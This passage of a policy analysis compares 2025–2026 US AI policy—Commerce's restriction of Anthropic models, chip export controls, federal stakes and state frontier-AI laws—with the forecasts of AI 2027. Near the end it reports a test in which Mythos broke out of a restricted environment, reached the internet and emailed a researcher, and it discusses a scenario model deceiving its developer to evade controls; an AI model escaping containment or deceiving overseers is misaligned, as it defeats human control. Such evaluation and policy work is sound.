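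The June directive is good evidence that the government could act quickly. Commerce acted three days after the model's release, before anyone had reported an attack, against a company valued at more than $900 billion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model. Kessler did little to discourage that view when a congressman asked how the government could get the next laboratory to cooperate. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

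But the administration also seems to have improvised. Officials had helped to test the safeguards for weeks, then reversed course after a warning from another company. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the White House had chosen a voluntary framework and then bypassed it, using the fastest and least accountable power it had. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, emphasised that the shutdown also took the models away from people who were using them to repair software. Anthropic eventually went back to selling nearly the same product to the same customers. By late September, the administration's terms for the industry included "police yourselves", as Basu put it.

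It is harder to judge whether officials singled out Anthropic. Rozenshtein cited reports that they had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the order proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. However, Anthropic had just released what it regarded as the best hacking model, so any government worried about hacking would probably have started with that model. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 also suggests that the order was not simply a vendetta. Hostility may help explain why Anthropic received a letter with penalties attached while OpenAI received a request.

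Amodei had called for stronger government powers two days before the letter. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he wanted mandatory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and thought the government should be able to block models that failed. In June his company complained that officials had used such a power without clear standards or written evidence. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could address this under existing law by publishing technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. Kessler, however, told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

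The evidence that the administration improvised is stronger than the evidence that it then withdrew. It restored Fable 5, but it retained Anthropic's promise of early access and later sought limits on cryptography research. It had shown that it was willing to stop a model, but not that it could pick the right one. According to Anthropic, much weaker models could reproduce the finding that prompted this action, the most drastic the federal government had taken against an AI product.

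Amazon could test Fable 5 because it was on the market. No outside researcher could give the White House a similar warning about an unreleased model like Agent-2. Officials learned of the cryptography results only because the laboratories chose to report them.

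## Chips, computing power and public ownership

The Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies in the six months before it cut foreign users off from Fable 5. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the figure in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese developers can train their own models on such chips, so the department's chip policy is hard to reconcile with its alarm about a single American model.

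The scenarios assumed a more consistent government. In *AI 2027*, the administration tightens chip controls as AI becomes more dangerous and draws up a plan to move other companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to go further and start its own AGI project.

### The chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The Biden administration first required licences for advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. The limits depended on how fast a chip computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but computed as fast as the restricted chips they were based on. In October 2023 the Commerce Department stopped using connection speed as a test and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP).

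A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones with high performance for their area. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below these limits. It is slow for training but has enough memory to run trained models well.

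| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Allowed until April 2025, then under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Barred until December 2025, then under licence |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Never allowed |

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, could have bought almost nothing. Most other countries would have faced a limit of 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 chips like the H200. The department also created its first export control on model weights, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶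 operations.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. American companies and foreign partners had protested it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, so its control on model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for a year and a half. The Commerce Department first restricted frontier models in 2026, when Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 instead of using the weights control. Five months later, the department deleted the control, its only general rule on exporting frontier models.

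### From the H20 to the H200

Trump's own decisions on chip exports went back and forth. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion loss, mostly on inventory it could no longer sell. Officials relented in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. Nvidia still sold few H20s, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

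Trump and Xi discussed chip purchases in South Korea that October, though Trump said they had not discussed Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that in December he announced Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 Commerce changed its rules to consider licences case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips with a TPP below 21,000. Exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough chips, limit shipments to China to half the volume they sold at home, and send the chips to an independent American laboratory for testing.

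Nvidia has its H200 chips made in Taiwan and could have shipped them directly to China. Under the arrangement, they went through the United States, where the government collected its share through a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This route has a legal advantage because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff at the export control bureau to speed up the approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD accounted for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips, and Tencent alone for 150,000. At 40% of their top speed, 150,000 H200s would perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Anthropic used less than a quarter of that to train most of its 2026 models.

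Deliveries were much slower than approvals. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, and that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

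Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in a single quarter. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At a roughly assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip, the quarter's sales came to between 80,000 and 96,000 chips, about a tenth of what Commerce had approved. China therefore gained far less computing power than the approvals allowed.

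### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in a foreign data centre. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but the company reinstated him later that month. The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips within days of his resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

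Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips they know will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. That is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of top speed for a year, they would perform just under 10²⁵ operations, enough to run existing models or train modest ones. Commerce counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips among them. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

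Commerce also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The Senate had still not passed the House's remote access bill. By controlling the chips instead of customers' access to them, officials avoided the question of whether remote use is an export, which had weakened their case against Anthropic.

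Commerce announced the rule but did not write it. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just complained that Commerce was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

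On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia had chosen to stop selling the H200 to China and had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The company could presumably resume H200 sales there.

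### The case for selling and the case against

Huang argues that restrictions give the Chinese market to Huawei, which can then develop its chips with guaranteed customers at home. He thinks licensed sales preserve American influence over Chinese AI. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

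The main argument against selling H200s to China is that the sales would ease Chinese companies' shortage of computing power, which they need a lot of to train and run large models. An H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20. While chips are scarce, each one sold to Tencent is also one that an American company cannot buy, although the January rule was supposed to prevent shortages in the US.

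Opposition to the sales crosses party lines. At the December hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

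Beijing's behaviour weakens Huang's argument. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and rationed imports of the H200, so they seem determined to build up domestic suppliers whether or not the United States sells. By August 2026, James thought Chinese chips had already cornered the market. Huang can reply that the 2022 and 2023 controls gave those chips their opening, and he may be partly right. But selling H200s in 2026 was unlikely to win the market back, and every chip that arrived added to China's computing power.

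The rationing also limited the harm that opponents feared. The government's 25% share of $2.4 billion is $600 million, which is too little to explain the policy. Trump's wish to protect his trade truce with Xi explains it better.

### Chip controls and the stakes

So far, the controls have changed more in response to trade talks and scandals than to what AI models can do, and they have not tightened steadily as AI improved. Commerce was approving H200 sales in the same spring that Mythos alarmed officials across the government. It tightened the rules in November because of a suspected smuggling operation, not a new AI ability. *AI 2027* has officials tighten the controls in August 2027 because AI research has become dangerously fast. That may still happen.

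Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which included a battle over chips by 2024, was more accurate, since the United States had imposed two rounds of controls by then. *AI 2027* was also close to right about China's chip supply. In that scenario, China relies in 2026 on smuggled chips, older foreign chips and its own. By November 2026, senators were proposing that the Commerce Department track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places, which is similar to the location tracking in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

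### Federal land, power and permits

At home, officials tried to make it easier for the whole industry to build data centres. In January 2025 Biden told the Pentagon and the Energy Department to each find at least three sites on federal land where companies could build AI data centres at their own expense. Trump revoked that order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land. The Energy Department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which dates from the Manhattan Project.

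Trump's July order also promised faster environmental reviews for data-centre projects that cost at least $500 million, add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or matter to national security. Agencies could support these projects with loans, grants and tax incentives. A year later, the Wilson Center found no completed data centres.

Trump came closest to favouring one laboratory on January 21, 2025, when he hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The money was private, and his later measures were open to any company that could afford to build data centres.

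None of these measures takes computing power from one laboratory and gives it to another, as the seizure plan in *AI 2027* would. The government has not reliably supported the leading company either. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic by the spring of 2026, when the company had the best hacking model.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition when he launched it on November 24, 2025. But its purpose is to use AI to speed up science. Trump told the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" with four main parts:

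- the national laboratories' supercomputers, together with secure cloud computing;
- large scientific datasets, many of which the government has collected over decades;
- AI models trained for particular sciences, and AI agents that can plan and evaluate experiments;
- robotic laboratories that can carry the experiments out.

The parts are meant to work as a loop. For example, an AI agent would propose a new battery material, a supercomputer would simulate it, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and researchers would use the results to improve the AI model. Trump gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

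The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories do much of the work. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed collaboration agreements, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. Trump's order provided no money and depended on congressional appropriations. Congress had provided $150 million for scientific AI models in that summer's tax and spending law, and the department announced more than $320 million in AI investments in December. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to fund a computing cluster costing about a trillion dollars, roughly 3,000 times the investments announced in December.

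The Department of Energy's planned hardware is more impressive than its budget. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a supercomputer planned with Nvidia and Oracle for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, with 100,000 Blackwell chips. Running at 40% of top speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶. If the government wanted to train a frontier model, getting the companies' researchers and methods and an order from the president would therefore be bigger obstacles than a shortage of chips.

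### Proposals for federal stakes in AI companies

The Trump administration was already buying stakes in companies when the idea of taking stakes in AI laboratories came up. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants the company was already due to receive. The government got no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters.

On June 5, 2026, the day he issued NSPM-11, Trump said the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump spoke of making the public partners in the AI revolution and called the idea "a beautiful thing". Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic stayed out, according to Tech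 Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds (summarised in Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic was then valued at more than $900 billion, so its 5% would have been worth more than $45 billion, about 140 times what the Energy Department announced for AI in December 2025. No company seems to have transferred shares as a result by early December 2026.

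These proposals were about sharing the profits of AI, and a 5% shareholder does not decide what a company trains. The government obtained more control when it approved the sale of U.S. Steel in June 2025, receiving a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI laboratory, with a veto over training runs, would give officials real control for very little money. A large ordinary holding could make the government less willing to hold a model back, since it would lose money each time it did.

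### How likely is a government-led project?

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* gave their authors' judgments of how far the government would go. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a more systematic attempt, a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming such an AI was built in the United States by 2035. Their median estimates averaged 34%.

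The organisers called this system AIR-10. In principle, they could test for it by giving some research teams ten weeks without recent AI tools and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who did not know which teams had used it found the results equally good. The standard covers research on algorithms and model designs, but not work on chips or large training runs.

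The definition of "government-led" requires the government to decide whether and when to start or stop developing the model, acquire the finished model, and decide how to use it. A president's power to halt a company's training run would not meet the definition if the government never received the model. Nor would a law that made companies hand over copies of their most powerful models, like the one Congress passes in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario.

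Before making their estimates, participants saw data on 35 past American innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. The government had led 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and military uses, and 40% of the general-purpose technologies, but only 23% of past AI developments. The right forecast so depends heavily on which of these categories AIR-10 most resembles. Participants estimated in private, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. They did not have to agree, and few changed their minds after the discussion.

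| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Government hires a single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds the system | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| Government uses legal powers to compel a company | 3% |

The forecasters' average was 28% and the policy experts' was 40%. The experts knew more about how Washington works, while the forecasters had better records of predicting events. But the groups were so small that the gap may mean little. If one of the five experts had answered 30 points lower, the experts' average would have fallen by six points, half the gap. Participants were also very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. On a related but looser question, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government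 project would develop "transformative AI".

The participants' reasons partly support Aschenbrenner. They thought military competition with China might push the government to act, and that the government had often led ambitious technical projects before. They cited tight budgets, a preference for private industry and a lack of expertise inside government as reasons it might not act. They also doubted that officials would notice in time, since an AI that speeds up research does nothing as visible as an attack. Events in 2025 and 2026 support that doubt, because hacking alarmed officials far more quickly than automated research did.

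By the workshop's definition, the government was far from leading a project in December 2026. The June order against Fable 5 came after Anthropic had trained the model, and did not make the government its owner. The Genesis Mission came closer in one respect, because the Energy Department would control any scientific model it trained itself. But the mission was not trying to build a general system that automates AI research, and the department's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies gave it no say over what they trained. A consortium, the form workshop participants thought most likely, would need many of the same companies, which would have to let the department decide when to start and stop their training runs.

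## Federal efforts to override state AI laws

A note in *AI 2027* lists overriding state laws among the favours the White House could do for OpenBrain in February 2027. Trump and his allies in Congress started trying to override state AI laws for the whole industry in 2025, and this became one of the administration's main goals in AI policy. By the start of December 2026, they had obtained neither a statute nor a court ruling that did so.

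### The moratorium of 2025

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*. Republicans in the House tried to block most such laws by putting a ten-year moratorium into a large tax and spending bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have barred states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have blocked rules on software that screens job applicants as well as rules on frontier models. States could have kept general laws, such as those against fraud, but Congress would have put almost nothing in place of the blocked laws.

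Supporters of the moratorium offered to shorten it to five years. The compromise collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had helped negotiate it, withdrew her support because she worried about its effect on child-protection laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

Three weeks later, in a speech launching his AI action plan, Trump again called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states". The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* quotes this line with approval. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that in November he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

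### Three state laws on frontier models

With the moratorium gone, states passed their own AI laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026. The three laws are similar. They cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden used in 2023, and they put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

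Those large companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights, and decide when to use a model internally or release it. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

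| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

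*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that a company can obey California's law without disclosing much. xAI, for example, published a framework that describes its safety practices only in cursory terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. The laws' shared threshold is also a problem, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below it and probably did not need a report, although the company would still need a framework if it had trained even one larger model.

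### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave several officials the job of putting pressure on states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
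- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding discretionary grants from states that would not agree to stop enforcing such laws while they received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
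- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order did not overturn any state law, as the law firm Taft points out in *Executive Order 14365*, and it could not have done so. Under Article VI, state law gives way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An agency's rule can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency the power to make it, but an executive order without such authority cannot.

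Trump's officials therefore had to find federal law that the state laws violated. One candidate was the Constitution's commerce clause, which courts interpret as barring states from discriminating against interstate trade or unduly burdening it. That argument looks weak against California's SB 53, which treats developers inside and outside the state alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law that in effect governs how farmers in other states raise pigs. The funding threats were also limited, because agencies can add new conditions to grants only with Congress's permission.

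The order put the most pressure on Colorado, which had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Trump claimed that the law might force models to produce false results to avoid treating protected groups differently. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed, though businesses had also objected to the original law. This was the closest the administration came to removing a state AI law.

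On July 1, 2026, more than three months late, the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comments on a draft statement that federal law could override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC's theory is right, it would have little effect on the three frontier laws, which require companies to disclose information but do not require them to change their models' answers.

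### The framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state borders and affects national security. States would also have lost the power to penalise developers when someone else used their models to break the law. They would have kept their general laws against fraud and their general laws protecting consumers and children, as well as their zoning powers over data centres and control over their own use of AI.

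All three frontier laws regulate development, so the framework would have displaced them. It proposed very little on catastrophic risks to replace them. It called for Congress to ensure that national security agencies had enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but opposed creating a new body to regulate AI. The companies would no longer have had their state duties, and would not have taken on comparable federal ones.

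The law firm McGuireWoods, in *White House Releases AI Legislative Recommendations* (2026), saw the request as an implicit admission that executive power might not be enough. The technology industry praised the framework, and Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a bill. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could stop the framework from becoming law, and Congress did not enact it.

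### The Great American AI Act

Two members of the House made a more serious offer. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more oversight of AI and wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to support a joint bill. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather reactions before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

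The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have given companies federal duties much like California's. It would also have given CAISI $100 million a year, a permanent legal basis and the power to write rules. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors and let them see unredacted records. The auditors would have had to judge whether a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder than judging whether a company has followed its own plan.

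In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still have regulated what happens after release. Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, thought courts would read the restriction more broadly than its sponsors, who presented it as a narrow trade. He pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, states could not enforce a chatbot law if companies could obey it only by changing how they train a model.

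On that reading, the draft would have displaced the three frontier laws and parts of a Texas law against AI systems built to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced state laws on children's use of chatbots, and the draft had no child-safety rules to replace them. Bullock considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption.

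The bill faced opposition from both parties. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, while some senior Republicans thought its preemption of state laws was too narrow. AI safety groups were divided. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was wary of strict requirements on companies.

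### The FRONTIER Act and the midterms

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets, though a court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force.

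The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, a power no state has claimed. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day for each violation. Federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through this process, so the bill would replace improvised measures such as the June letter to Anthropic, at least where the stated reason was catastrophic risk.

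Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the November elections, Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people better than the federal one. This would reverse the administration's aim. California could keep tightening its rules, and companies would still face different rules in different states. Trump could veto such a bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress regardless.

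### One national rule or many

One argument for a single national rule is that fifty sets of requirements are costly and hard to follow, especially for start-ups. A model trained in one state goes on sale in all of them the same day. A large state such as California can also end up making policy for the whole country, because developers won't build a separate model for it. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promised companies "a single, clear national standard", in Trahan's words (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

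Bullock gives a stronger reason, that the federal government is better placed than the states to regulate AI. If AI becomes a serious danger to national security, the federal government will have to deal with it, and building the staff and expertise to do so takes years. A state's financial regulator cannot easily supervise how a company on the other side of the country trains its models, and no state can draw on classified intelligence.

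Those who favour state action point to Congress's record. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* argues that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. States have acted faster, and they can strengthen their laws as models become more dangerous. A federal law that froze their powers in 2026 might leave the country with that year's rules long after advances in AI had made them inadequate.

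The patchwork complaint is weak against these three laws, because they copy one another and apply to a handful of companies that can easily afford to comply. It is stronger against the hundreds of other AI bills, which differ widely and can affect small firms. The argument from competence is a strong reason for Congress to pass a law, but not for removing state rules before it does. Removing them first was the flaw in the moratorium and the March framework. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it would replace each state duty with a federal one, though it would still stop states from going further in those areas.

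### OpenBrain under state law

*AI 2027* follows one company and a president and barely mentions states. By the end of 2026, however, most of the binding safety duties on frontier developers came from states. The federal testing scheme was voluntary, and Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models had lasted 18 days. Kokotajlo and Lifland's omission is partly understandable, because when they published in April 2025, no state had imposed such duties, and California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill about six months earlier.

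State law could have changed the scenario in October 2027, when the public learns from a leaked memo that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The three laws count it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A company in OpenBrain's position would have to tell officials in New York and Illinois within 72 hours of discovering this, and officials in California within 15 days. People outside the president's circle would then know, even if the reports stayed confidential. The laws would have done less about China's theft of Agent-2, because they require companies to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to harm. And since the laws mainly require disclosure, state officials could not simply have ordered OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

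Kokotajlo and Lifland were right that a White House friendly to AI companies would want to override state AI laws, and that Congress would be slow to act on AI. But a president needs Congress to override a state law, and Congress was too slow to do that or to regulate AI companies.

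## How well the scenarios' picture of government has held up

The claim about state laws could be judged untested, because February 2027 has not arrived; right, because it anticipated what the White House would want; or wrong, because it misjudged what a president could do alone.

### Two ways to score a claim

Calendar scoring checks only whether an event happened by the scenario's date. It needs little judgement, and an author cannot easily explain away a miss. But it can count an error about the pace of AI as an error about government. If AI advances more slowly than the author expected, officials will face each situation later, and their responses will miss the scenario's dates even if the author predicted those responses correctly.

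Stage scoring keeps the two errors apart. It has three steps:

1. Find the ability that the scenario tied to the government's action.
2. Find the first real model with that ability.
3. Compare what the real government did next with what the scenario's government did over a similar length of time.

Each step gives the grader some freedom, which someone who wants a scenario to look good or bad can exploit.

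### The Agent-2 briefing, scored both ways

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain briefs officials on Agent-2 in February 2027, and the president at first responds only by adding security terms to a contract. That date is still two months away, so this part of the scenario can't yet be scored by the calendar. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 22 months between the scenario's publication and the briefing would become about 34, which would move the briefing to February 2028.

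Stage scoring can give a verdict now, but the grader must first decide which real model corresponds to Agent-2. Anthropic's Mythos is the obvious candidate, but reviewers disagree about which of the scenario's agents its hacking matches. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a review by a forecasting group, compared it with a passage about the earlier Agent-1, which becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. The person who runs an independent tracker of the scenario's predictions matched it to Agent-2 instead. FutureSearch thought Mythos had not reached Agent-2's ability to survive on its own, though it had come uncomfortably close in one test. Researchers told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment, and it chained four software flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher.

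Agent-2 also triples the pace of its developer's algorithmic progress. In a survey that the AI Futures Project cited in February 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project thought this implied much less than a doubling for AI research as a whole, since experiments also need computing power. Outsiders can't easily tell when a model reaches a threefold effect, because the companies hold most of the figures.

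| Ability used for the match | Real counterpart | Verdict on the president's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks well as a side effect of learning to code (Agent-1) | Mythos, April 2026 | Wrong: at this stage officials in the scenario only receive a reassurance from the company |
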